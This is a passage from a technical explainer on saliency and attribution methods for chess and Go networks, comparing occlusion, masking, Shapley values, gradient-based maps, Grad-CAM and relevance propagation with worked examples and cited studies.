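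The channel doesn't recognise ladders as such, because its values barely changed when moving a stone removed the ladder. The boards were also artificial. The network was much worse at judging ladders that began with more or fewer stones, possibly because players rarely play ladders out and the training games contained few long ones. So even a carefully matched pair of boards can fall outside what the network was trained on.

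### Training on masked boards

Extrapolation would be less of a concern if the network had trained on boards with pieces hidden. Hammersborg and Strümke built their information-importance maps on this idea. They placed a second network, the masker, in front of the chess network. For each square and each type of piece, the masker outputs a probability that the input entry stays visible, and a random draw decides whether it is kept or set to zero.

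The two networks train together. The chess network learns to match the move distribution of an existing Leela-style network, while a penalty pushes the masker to leave as little visible as possible. The resulting map shows the probability that each piece stays visible. Because the chess network never receives a hidden entry, Hammersborg and Strümke describe the map as a guaranteed account of the information that network uses.

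The guarantee applies only to the new network, a copy trained to imitate the original because retraining the original with a masker would have taken too much compute. The copy may arrive at the same move in a different way. A stronger penalty hides more but usually makes the copy less accurate. Many combinations of masker and chess network were also very unstable in training. In one puzzle, the masker hid the bishop that should make the winning move, and the copy apparently failed to find the move. The map for that puzzle therefore doesn't show how the original network solves it.

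A low score can also mean that a piece is easy to guess. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the masker gave little importance to the king that White was about to checkmate. The king was on a common square beside its rook, and Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the copy could infer its location. When they moved the king to a less common square, its importance rose considerably. The conditional meaning of absence has the same drawback, since it assigns no importance to a piece that can be inferred from the rest of the board.

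The masker receives the full board before deciding what to hide, so its choices may also encode information about the hidden pieces. For example, if it left an irrelevant pawn visible only when a bishop was on e3, the copy could learn to infer the bishop from the pawn. The map would then highlight the pawn and omit the bishop, even though the copy's move depended on the bishop. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge a similar risk, that the penalty may lead the networks to obscure information instead of removing it.

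## What does removing one piece at a time miss?

Removing one piece at a time measures each piece's effect while all the others stay on the board. This is enough if the pieces affect the output independently. But pieces often work together or do the same job, and then one piece's score depends on which others are present.

### Backups and partners

Suppose a Go network extends a group caught in a ladder whenever the ladder fails. Two stones, A and B, stand in the ladder's path, and either is enough to break it. Let the output be 1 if the network extends the group and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either stone alone leaves the output at 1, because the other still breaks the ladder. Both stones therefore score zero, even though the network wouldn't extend without at least one of them.

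Suppose a chess network sacrifices its queen only when a rook can give mate afterwards and a bishop guards the opposing king's escape square. Removing either piece stops the sacrifice, so occlusion attributes the whole effect to each.

| | Ladder: either is enough | Sacrifice: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither A nor B | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with B only | 1 | 0 |
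| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of A by single removal | 0 | 1 |
| Score of B by single removal | 0 | 1 |

In both examples, removing A and B together changes the output by 1, but their individual scores add up to 0 for the ladder and 2 for the sacrifice.

An analyst can detect both patterns by also removing the two pieces together. If $f(AB)$ is the output with both pieces, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ are the outputs with only one, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the output with neither, the pair's score is

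$$I(A,B) = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\emptyset)$$

This gives −1 for the ladder and +1 for the sacrifice. It would be 0 if the two effects simply added up.

Testing every pair takes 435 extra boards for 30 chess pieces and 7,140 for 120 Go stones, which is feasible for a network without search. But if there are three ladder breakers, removing any two still changes nothing. Hiding a 3 by 3 window removes several stones at once, but it covers two ladder breakers only if they are close together.

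### The Shapley value

The Shapley value considers every combination of pieces. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a board, the calculation starts with none of the pieces under study and adds them one at a time, recording how much each changes the output when it arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

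$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ pieces, and $S$ is a set of pieces already on the board when piece $i$ is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those pieces come before $i$.

With two pieces there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half. The Shapley value of A is

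$$\text{Ladder: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{Sacrifice: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

B gets the same by symmetry. In both examples the values now add up to 1, the total effect of the two pieces. This always works, because the changes in any one order lead from the board without the pieces to the full board:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(N) - f(\emptyset)$$

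The Shapley value corrects the totals, but it gives each ladder breaker and each attacker the same value, one half. A map of Shapley values therefore can't show whether two pieces are backups or partners, though the pair's score can.

### Two rooks against a queen

Francesco Spinnato applied Shapley values to individual chess pieces in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for computing these values. Spinnato notes that earlier work by Pálsson and Björnsson had divided Stockfish's evaluation among broader concepts such as material and king safety.

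One of his positions is small enough to work out by hand. White has a king and rooks on e4 and e3, and Black has a king and a queen on c6. The output is White's probability of winning, which he calculates from the engine's score with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

where $s$ is the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Without this conversion, a forced mate would enter the averages as an arbitrarily large number. The kings stay on the board throughout, which leaves three pieces and eight combinations:

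| Pieces besides the kings | White's win probability |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 0.500 |
| Rook e4 and the queen | 0.277 |
| Rook e3 and the queen | 0.283 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
| The queen | 0.017 |
| None | 0.500 |

Removing one piece at a time uses only the first four rows. The e4 rook scores 0.500 − 0.283 = +0.217, the e3 rook scores 0.500 − 0.277 = +0.223, and the queen scores 0.500 − 0.997 = −0.497. These scores sum to −0.057. The real position and the bare kings both have a value of 0.5, so scores that divided the difference between those two values among the pieces would sum to zero.

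The Shapley values use all eight rows. Three pieces can arrive in six orders, and each row below shows how much each piece changes the probability when it arrives:

| Order of arrival | Rook e4 | Rook e3 | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4, e3, queen | +0.483 | +0.014 | −0.497 |
| e3, e4, queen | +0.017 | +0.480 | −0.497 |
| e4, queen, e3 | +0.483 | +0.223 | −0.706 |
| e3, queen, e4 | +0.217 | +0.480 | −0.697 |
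| Queen, e4, e3 | +0.260 | +0.223 | −0.483 |
| Queen, e3, e4 | +0.217 | +0.266 | −0.483 |
| Average | +0.280 | +0.281 | −0.561 |

The averages match the +0.28, +0.28 and −0.56 that Spinnato reports, and they add up to zero.

The table also shows that two pieces can be backups for each other on one board but not on another. Without the queen, adding one rook takes White from a draw to an almost certain win, and adding the other contributes less than 0.02 more. The rooks' pair score is then −0.466. With the queen on the board, it is only −0.043, so each rook adds nearly the same amount whether or not the other is there.

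Part of this redundancy comes from measuring the effect as a change in win probability. Probabilities of 0.980 and 0.997 correspond to leads of about 10.6 and 15.8 pawns. The extra rook therefore adds roughly five pawns, a rook's usual value, to the engine's score, but it barely changes the win probability, which is already close to 1. The same can happen with a policy network's move probabilities. Two pieces that seem redundant when the output is a probability may have separate effects on the log-odds.

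### What goes into the average

The Shapley formula for $n$ pieces gives the same total weight, $1/n$, to each possible number of other pieces on the board. Removing one piece while all the others are present therefore accounts for only $1/n$ of the average. That is a third for the two rooks and the queen, and 7% for 14 pieces. With 14 pieces, half the weight falls on boards with six or fewer of the other 13.

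Spinnato warns that a Shapley value, being an average over many boards, is not the change that would follow from removing the piece, and that many of those boards could never arise in a game. Stockfish can still search them, but a policy network may give unreliable outputs on boards unlike those it was trained on. Its training data will include sparse endgame boards, but few with both queens, a knight and hardly any pawns, which a random selection of middlegame pieces can easily produce.

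Another of Spinnato's examples shows how much these other boards can matter. White is losing, with a win probability of 0.031, and White's pawn on f4 has a Shapley value of −0.16. He explains that without the pawn, White would give mate on several of the altered boards. The pawn stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7, so Black is in check on every board that keeps the rook but not the pawn, and all those boards are illegal if it is White's turn.

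When the engine rejects a board as illegal, Spinnato gives the turn to the other side. If the board is still illegal, as when both kings are in check, he scores it as a draw, 0.5. These rules let the calculation continue, but they affect the result. Changing the turn can decide a sharp position, and the default score may count a board as drawn when one side is far ahead. A piece that blocks many checks will have more of these adjusted scores in its average than a piece that blocks few.

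Additivity also affects comparisons between pieces. In an endgame where White's win probability is 0.975, Spinnato finds that White's rook on b2 contributes 0.56 for its side and Black's rook on b5 only 0.32. He attributes the difference to pawns limiting the black rook's mobility. He may be right, but the contributions of White's pieces must total 0.475 more than those of Black's, because the evaluation is that far above 0.5. Some of the gap between the rooks may reflect White's overall advantage rather than the rooks' mobility.

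### The cost of trying every combination

The number of boards doubles with each additional piece, so 10 pieces give 1,024 boards, 14 give 16,384 and 30 give more than a billion. Spinnato evaluated at most 10,000 altered boards per position and gave Stockfish 0.1 seconds for each one, compared with 5 seconds for the original. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and an analysis of that size took around five minutes on a laptop. The unequal search times are another source of error, because Stockfish might have scored some altered boards differently with 5 seconds.

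A policy network needs only one run for each board, so sampling takes much less compute. An analyst can draw random orders, add the pieces in each order and average the change each piece makes. For 30 pieces, 100 orders take about 3,000 runs. In the ladder example, each breaker's change is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, so its average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.05. That is accurate enough to find the breakers but not to rank pieces with similar values.

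Applying the formula to a few pieces and leaving the rest in place takes less computation. Six candidate pieces have only 64 combinations, and every board keeps most of the original position. The six values add up to the difference between the original output and the output without those pieces. However, the analyst has to choose the pieces in advance, and a single-removal map is a poor guide because it can show no effect for pieces that back up others. Spinnato suggests treating groups of pieces as units, which also reduces the number of combinations but gives each group a single value.

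### From evaluations to moves

Spinnato's values explain an engine's evaluation, not a move distribution. The formula works for any numerical output, so $f$ could be the log-odds of the network's chosen move. The analyst would then have to decide how to handle boards where that move is impossible.

In the mating position from Lin and colleagues, White's queen has to stay on h3 for queen takes h7 to be possible. To explain why the network preferred pawn takes g7, the analyst would also have to keep the pawn on f6 and the black knight it captures. These three pieces and the kings would stay on every board, so none of them would get a score. Some combinations of the remaining pieces would leave White's king in check, which could make one or both moves illegal.

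The bare board is also a less natural baseline for a move than for an evaluation. Two bare kings are a draw, so 0.5 is a sensible baseline for the probability of winning. A move has no such neutral value, so its baseline is whatever probability the network gives it on the emptiest board. The Shapley values account only for the difference between that baseline and the move's probability in the full position.

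If the output is a probability, a piece could also get a negative Shapley value for the chosen move simply because it has moves of its own. Removing the piece removes those moves, which raises the probabilities of the remaining ones. Using the difference between two moves' logits as the output avoids this, as long as both moves are legal on every board.

Maps can also differ between engines. Spinnato compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both evaluated the position as better for White, but the white rook on f6 had much more weight than the black queen on h8 in Stockfish's map, while the two pieces had similar weights in Leela's. Fritz and Fürnkranz's *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021) tests SARFA, a method for explaining moves, with several chess engines and kinds of position, and proposes fixes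 for it.

### How stones combine in a Go network

Shapley values divide the output among the pieces but don't show which pieces act together. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked for the stones already on the board that combine with the newest stone to affect a network's evaluation. They studied the value network of ELF OpenGo, an open-source program built to AlphaGo Zero's design, so their maps don't explain the program's policy either.

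They began by narrowing the search to part of the board. They trained smaller-view copies, called student networks, to imitate the value network while seeing only one region. Four students saw overlapping 13 by 13 regions, one in each corner, and nine others saw overlapping 10 by 10 regions. For each set, a further network learned how much weight to give each student in a particular position, so that

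$$\hat{y} \approx \alpha_1 y_1 + \alpha_2 y_2 + \dots + \alpha_n y_n$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the full network's output, $y_i$ is a student's output and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Ling and colleagues then changed the input at the newest stone and calculated $|\alpha_i \Delta y_i|$ for each region, where $\Delta y_i$ is the change in that student's output. From each set they kept the region with the largest result.

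Next, they ran the two selected students and the full value network with and without the newest stone and compared the internal values. They multiplied each internal value's contribution to the output by the relative change that the new stone had caused, then traced the result back to the input. A stone therefore scores highly if it feeds the same internal patterns as the newest stone. They added the results from all three networks to produce the final map.

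In one position, the map for a new black stone highlights a white stone that the new stone threatens to capture, a black stone that helps with the capture, and another black stone that the new stone helps to escape. Go players suggested these possible reasons for the highlights.

Ling and colleagues also asked four-dan players, who are strong amateurs, to mark how strongly each stone worked with the new one. The average Jaccard similarity between the players' marks and the maps was 0.3633, where 1 is perfect agreement. If this is the usual weighted version, the players and the maps assigned about 53% of the total strength to the same stones in the same amounts. The players gave the maps an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good".

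It's hard to say whether 0.36 is high without knowing how well two players would agree. Ling and colleagues say that no exact correct answer exists, partly because AlphaGo's knowledge sometimes went beyond human understanding. Agreement with players also doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network. A shared internal pattern doesn't guarantee a joint effect on the output either, because later layers may cancel it.

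Removing stones would be a more direct test. The analyst would run the value network on four boards: with both stones, without the newest stone, without its supposed partner, and without either. If the pairs that the maps mark most strongly also had large pair scores, positive or negative, that would support the maps without relying on human judgement.

### Empty squares and open lines

Shapley values computed by removing pieces still don't measure the effect of empty squares. The boards being averaged contain only pieces from the original position, so a square that starts empty stays empty on all of them. An analyst has to put a piece on an empty square to test its effect.

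Suppose White's move depends on an open e-file for a rook on e1. A pawn of either color on e4 would block the rook, but a white pawn would also attack d5 and f5, while a black pawn could be captured by the rook. If the move's log-odds fall by about the same amount with either pawn, the blocked line is the likely cause. Placing each pawn on d4 instead provides a comparison, because it adds the same material without blocking the rook.

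An open file causes the same double counting as the queen sacrifice. If the rook needs all six squares from e2 to e7 to be empty, a pawn on any one of them closes the file, so each square gets the whole effect. The Shapley value would give each square a sixth of it. It may be clearer to treat the file as a single feature, either open or blocked, and give it one number.

In Go, an empty point can be a liberty, part of a group's living space or the network's predicted next move. Adding a stone there removes the liberty but also gives one side an extra stone, so the analyst should try both colours. The test can't score the point of the predicted move, because a stone there makes the move illegal. Similarly, chess maps can't score the piece that makes the move.

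### Kings and the side to move

A chess engine can't evaluate a board without a king, so removal gives the kings no score even when they decide the game. In one of Spinnato's positions, both queens are pinned, and White's best move is king to h8, which prepares mate by the queen on c8. His map gives the white bishop the second-highest value and the black queen the lowest, but it gives no value to the white king, the piece that should move. In a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move is also a quiet king move, to g1, and the king again has no value on the map.

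Moving the king avoids the illegal board. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis from the University of Debrecen, scores pieces by shifting them as well as removing them. It adapts LIME, a method that alters an input many times and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs:

$$f \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

In the standard version, $z_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ is present and 0 if absent, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the piece's importance. If all four boards count equally, the fit gives one half to each ladder breaker and each attacker, the same as the Shapley value. The thesis reports results about as good as those of the best existing methods on 102 chess puzzles.

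Shifting the king, unlike removing a piece, tests whether the output depends on the king's particular square. The result may vary with the new square. A king moved from g1 might be safe on h1 but exposed on f2, so the analyst should report the result for each destination or at least say which ones went into the average. The new square also has to be legal, and moving a king from e1 means clearing White's castling rights from the input.

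Removing pieces also misses the side to move, which can matter more than any piece on the board. In chess, changing it replaces all the legal moves with the opponent's, so the two move distributions can't be compared move by move. The analyst can still compare the value outputs if both are expressed from the same player's side. For networks such as AlphaZero and Leela, the program also has to turn the board around and swap the two sides' piece planes. Go allows a fuller comparison because both players can usually play on the same empty points. If a network gives a point a high probability for both Black and White, the point is probably valuable to both sides, and a map of the existing stones wouldn't show that.

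## How does occlusion compare with gradient-based saliency?

Occlusion removes a whole piece and measures how the output changes. Gradient-based saliency calculates how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each number in the input planes. The two methods can rank the same pieces very differently, partly because a piece is either present or absent, so the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing the piece.

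### A slope for every entry

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. If $f$ is the output under study and $x_{k,q}$ is the number in plane $k$ at point $q$, the slope is

$$g_{k,q} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{k,q}}$$

Training calculates similar slopes, working backwards from the output layer by layer to find how each weight affects the error. For a saliency map, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass give all the slopes, of which there are 119 × 64 = 7,616 for AlphaZero's chess input.

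A map has one number per square, so the analyst has to combine the planes. Mandai and Kaneko did this in Go by adding up the absolute slopes at each point. In chess, the twelve planes for the current pieces have 768 entries, of which at most 32 are 1s. The slopes for the other entries correspond to pieces that aren't there, such as a black queen on e4, and some correspond to impossible ones, such as a pawn on the first rank. A bright square on a summed map may therefore be due to an absent piece.

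The choice of output matters here too. If $f$ is a move's probability, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x} - \sum_b p_b \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x}\right)$$

When $p_a$ is close to 1, the two terms in brackets nearly cancel, so every slope is close to zero. For example, a recapture might have a probability of 99.9%, with only one alternative move. If the gap between the two logits changes at a rate of 1 with a piece's entry, that entry's slope is about 0.001 for the probability and 1 for the log-odds.

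**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by its input entry. In a plane of 0s and 1s, this keeps the slopes for the pieces on the board and sets the rest to zero. For a piece on the board, the result estimates the effect of removing it, assuming the slope stays constant as the entry goes from 1 to 0.

The invented Go corner from earlier shows another limit of gradient-based saliency. The logit of the capture at b1 was the white plane's entry at b2 plus three times the one-liberty plane's entry there. The slopes are 1 and 3, so gradient times input gives the white stone a score of 4, which is how much the logit falls when that stone is removed. Each of the three black stones around it scores 0, although removing any of them lowers the logit by 3. This happens because the black stones affect the logit only through the liberty count, which ordinary program code computes before the network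 runs, and the backward pass stops at the network's input.

### The gradient is one end of a path

For a single piece, there is an exact relation between the two methods. Let $a$ be the piece's entry, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and hold the rest of the input fixed. The effect of removing the piece is

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(a)\,da$$

The integral is the average slope along the path from absent to present, which is what occlusion measures. The gradient is $f'(1)$, the slope where the piece is fully present. The two are equal if the output is linear in that entry, because the slope is then constant.

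Networks are rarely linear. Many contain units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and these make slopes change abruptly. A simple case is

$$f(a) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - 2a)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2 as $a$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then saturates, staying at 1 up to $a = 1$. The gradient at $a = 1$ is therefore 0, even though removing the piece lowers the output from 1 to 0. A network might behave this way if half of the usual signal from a defending bishop were enough to switch on a feature for "the queen is protected".

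The gradient can also be far too large:

| Output | With the piece | Without it | Removal effect | Gradient at $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - 2a)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0,\, 10a - 9)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The slope can even have the wrong sign, if the output overshoots on the way up and comes back down before $a$ reaches 1.

The entry on a real board is always 0 or 1, so three networks with these outputs would behave identically in every game and have the same occlusion maps. Their gradient maps would differ, with the piece bright in one and blank in another.

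Darkening a pixel slightly gives another possible photograph, and training images contain many shades. But a square either has a pawn or doesn't, so no training position contains 0.9 of a pawn. The training data therefore determine the gradient for a pawn input only indirectly, through what the network learned from whole pawns.

A trained network's gradients can still be informative. In Go, Mandai and Kaneko's removal tests supported their gradient rankings on average after the opening, though such tests can't rule out that gradients miss individual stones that matter.

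### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem by averaging slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst builds perhaps 50 inputs at equal steps along the line, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

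In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the method gives the piece a score of 1, the same as removing it. With more pieces the two methods follow different paths. A baseline of zeros makes every piece fade in together, so that halfway along, the board holds half of each piece. Occlusion removes one piece while the others stay fully present. The ladder with two breakers and the queen sacrifice from the previous section show what this changes, if their outputs are $\min(1,\, a + b)$ and $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$:

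| Score of each piece | Ladder: either is enough | Sacrifice: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Single removal | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |

Here integrated gradients divides the total as the Shapley value does, but it requires running the network on boards full of fractional pieces. If the baseline is instead the same board without one piece, only that piece changes between the baseline and the actual board, and its integrated gradients score equals its occlusion score.

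The baseline also determines which squares can get a nonzero score. With a baseline of all zeros, an empty square scores zero in every piece plane because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data as another common baseline. If a white pawn stands on e4 in 30% of the positions, the average for that entry is 0.3. On a board without that pawn, the difference is −0.3, so the missing pawn can get a nonzero score.

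Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, used such a baseline to find which input planes a chess network relies on. They had extended an AlphaZero-style input of 39 planes with features including a mask of all of each player's pieces, the material difference and a plane for pieces giving check. They also dropped the planes for colour and move number. Networks with the new input were about 97 Elo stronger (±30).

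They then calculated integrated gradients for the value output and averaged the scores for each plane. The piece planes had the largest scores, some positive and some negative. Among the new planes, the two masks ranked highest. The colour plane, the move history and the planes for the kings seemed to matter little.

Czech and colleagues warn that the low score of the king planes may be misleading. A king is always on the board, and its position sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, so the scores can cancel. Other planes can be affected too. If the baseline is the mean of the same positions whose scores are averaged, every plane would average exactly zero if the value output were linear in the inputs, however strongly the plane affected each evaluation, because differences from a mean add up to zero. With that baseline, nonzero averages come only from the nonlinear part of the network's response.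 Averaging absolute scores would avoid the cancellation.

The masks repeat information that the piece planes already contain, so integrated gradients splits a piece's importance among several planes, depending on which copy the network uses. Occlusion can remove the piece from all of them at once, which gives it a single score. This is useful for finding which pieces on a given board drive the network's output, while the per-plane scores help in deciding which inputs to give a network.

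### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the input. On a board network, each of this layer's channels usually has one cell for each point. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, compute the slope of the score under study, taken before the softmax, with respect to each cell. They average the slopes within a channel to get the channel's weight, add up the weighted channels and set negative totals to zero:

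$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_q \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial A^k_q} \qquad M(q) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_q\Big)$$

Here $A^k_q$ is the value of channel $k$ at point $q$, $Z$ is the number of points, and $z_a$ is the logit of the move.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM produced maps very similar to occlusion maps with orders of magnitude less computation. Pang and Ito used both methods in Go, and combined the Grad-CAM maps with the board to mark the areas that might explain a predicted move.

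The averaging step suits boards less well than photographs, where an object is the same thing wherever it appears. Suppose one channel has a 1 on each of the ten squares that White protects, and the logit of queen takes h7 rises by 2 because h7 is among them. The slope is 2 at h7 and 0 at the other 63 squares, so the channel's weight is 2/64, or about 0.03. The map then puts 0.03 on all ten protected squares, although nine of them had no effect on the move. Multiplying slope by value on each square, without averaging first, would mark only h7.

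A bright cell in the last layer also doesn't necessarily reflect the piece on that square. After many convolutions, each cell can hold information from anywhere on the board. In the knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues analyzed, for example, the most important square in Leela's middle layers was empty. A Grad-CAM map can correctly show where the network holds relevant information but give little indication of which pieces that information came from.

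Hammersborg and Strümke tried Grad-CAM on AlphaZero-style chess networks with 20 residual blocks. The maps highlighted important pieces and squares but left other pieces blank, and they thought it safe to assume that those pieces also affected the network's output. They also cited doubts about the method's general reliability. Later tests that randomise a network's weights can address these doubts.

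Their objection to the blank pieces is plausible, but it rests on judgement about the position, not a test of the network. Some pieces may be blank because negative totals are set to zero. If White's pawn on g2 lowers the logit of a mating move, as in Lin and colleagues' position, the information about it can push a total below zero, and the map then leaves the pawn blank. Removing the blank pieces one at a time would show how many of the blanks are wrong.

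### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output itself backwards. It assigns the whole output score to the output neuron as "relevance" and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer. If a neuron with a relevance of 4 received 3 from one source and 1 from another, they get 3 and 1. The analyst repeats this down to the input planes and adds up the relevance at each point.

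Under this rule, an entry of 0 receives no relevance, so an empty square scores zero in the piece planes. Sarpong and Commey note that a common version of the method gives the same result as gradient times input if the network uses the simple cut-off units described above and adds no constants. Real networks usually add constants, which can absorb relevance. In the saturation example, the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant 1 in the formula, because the other term is zero when the piece is present. The basic rule therefore assigns the piece zero relevance, and the gradient is also zero. Other versions of the rule handle such cases differently.

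Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used relevance propagation to follow game-playing agents through training. They chose it because its maps are typically sharper and more localised than gradient maps, and because it takes less computation than perturbation methods such as occlusion, which need many runs for each input. The difference in computation matters when the maps have to be remade at every stage of training.

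Beylier and colleagues studied agents on Atari games, a version of Pong, and simulated tasks with a muscle-driven arm, but not on board games. For each of 50 fixed inputs, they selected the neurons in the last hidden layer that accounted for 90% of the relevance. They then traced these neurons' relevance back to the input and added it up over the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball. Since the inputs stayed the same, any change in the totals during training came from changes in the network's weights.

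In the brick-breaking game Breakout, relevance first shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle under all four learning algorithms. The bricks' share of relevance later rose to about 60% in agents that learn Q-values, but stayed at about 20% in agents that learn a policy directly. Changing the colour of the bricks drastically lowered the Q-value agents' scores but barely affected the policy agents' scores. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group.

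The colour change matters more than the choice of saliency method because it shows that the Q-value agents' play depended on the bricks' appearance. The main Breakout patterns also appeared with plain gradients, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and with perturbation. Adding up pixel scores by object may help the methods agree, since disagreements about single pixels can disappear in the totals. A similar study of a chess network could add up scores by type of piece, or by distance from the predicted move, and compare stages of training. However, the policy-learning agents share their last hidden layer between policy and value, so their profiles can't show which of the two outputs relied on an object.

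### What each approach is good for

Gradient-based saliency avoids several of occlusion's problems because it keeps every piece on the board. No move becomes illegal, and no king goes missing. It can also score the kings and the piece that makes the move, which occlusion can't. A plain gradient covers empty squares and absent pieces in the same pass. But a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and the effect of adding or removing a whole piece may be quite different.

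Occlusion needs only the program's output, so it works on Stockfish, whose search has no usable gradients, and on programs whose code isn't available. Mandai and Kaneko's gradient maps for tree search covered only a simplified version of the search. Occlusion also measures the effect of a real, repeatable change to the board. If removing a bishop lowers a move's log-odds by 2, the network's output differs by that amount between the two boards, even if the reason is unknown.

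The saving in computation is smaller on boards than on photographs:

| Method | Passes for one chess position | Scores empty squares? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Only with a suitable baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes, from internal values |
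| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Occlusion by removal | At most 31 forward | No |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so integrated gradients with 50 steps takes more computation than removing every chess piece in turn, but less than removing every stone in turn from a Go position with 200 stones.

Comparing several methods doesn't easily settle which positions matter, because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When a gradient map and an occlusion map disagree about a piece, the analyst can trace the cause by setting the piece's entry to values between 0 and 1 and observing the network's output. An output that stays flat for values near 1 indicates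 saturation.

### A direct test on a small board

*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a thesis by Pálsson (2024), includes a direct comparison of occlusion and gradient-based saliency from a 2021 study with Yngvi Björnsson. The study used the board game Breakthrough, on a board of five columns and six rows. Each side starts with ten identical pieces on its two nearest rows. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to reach the far row wins.

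The two researchers trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 games against itself. Its input has three planes: the mover's pieces, the opponent's pieces and the mover's colour. It has no history planes, so an analyst can remove a piece without leaving copies of it in earlier positions. They explained the value output with seven methods: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, an estimate of the Shapley value from random orders, GradientShap and DeepLIFT. GradientShap averages gradients between the input and a set of baselines. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, and can give a nonzero score to a piece whose gradient is zero.

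In the first test, they took 10,000 positions from the network's own games, removed the piece that a method ranked highest for the player to move, and let the program play on against itself. If the ranking is good, removing that piece should make the player lose more often. They repeated the test with the lowest-ranked piece. The table gives the percentage of games won from positions the network rated about even and from those it rated clearly winning.

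| Method | Even: highest removed | Even: lowest removed | Winning: highest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51 | 51 | 90 |
| Occlusion | 31 | 46 | 50 |
| LIME | 34 | 55 | 51 |
| Shapley estimate | 38 | 58 | 51 |
| DeepLIFT | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| GradientShap | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 | 56 |
| Gradient times input | 49 | 52 | 66 |

In even positions, removing the piece that gradient times input ranked highest barely changed the network's output, while removing the top piece from any other method lowered it by at least 13 percentage points. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also use the network's internals, but they compare the position with an empty board, and both did far better. This is consistent with saturation being the main problem with the plain gradient, though the study didn't test for it.

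The differences among the other methods are less certain. If the nine groups of positions were about equal in size, each percentage rests on roughly 1,100 games, so gaps of three or four points are weak evidence of a real difference. Occlusion also had an advantage because the test removes one piece, and occlusion ranks pieces by removing them one at a time. Removing the lowest-ranked piece sometimes helped the player. Pálsson suggests that the removal may avoid zugzwang, a position in which a player would rather not move but has to.

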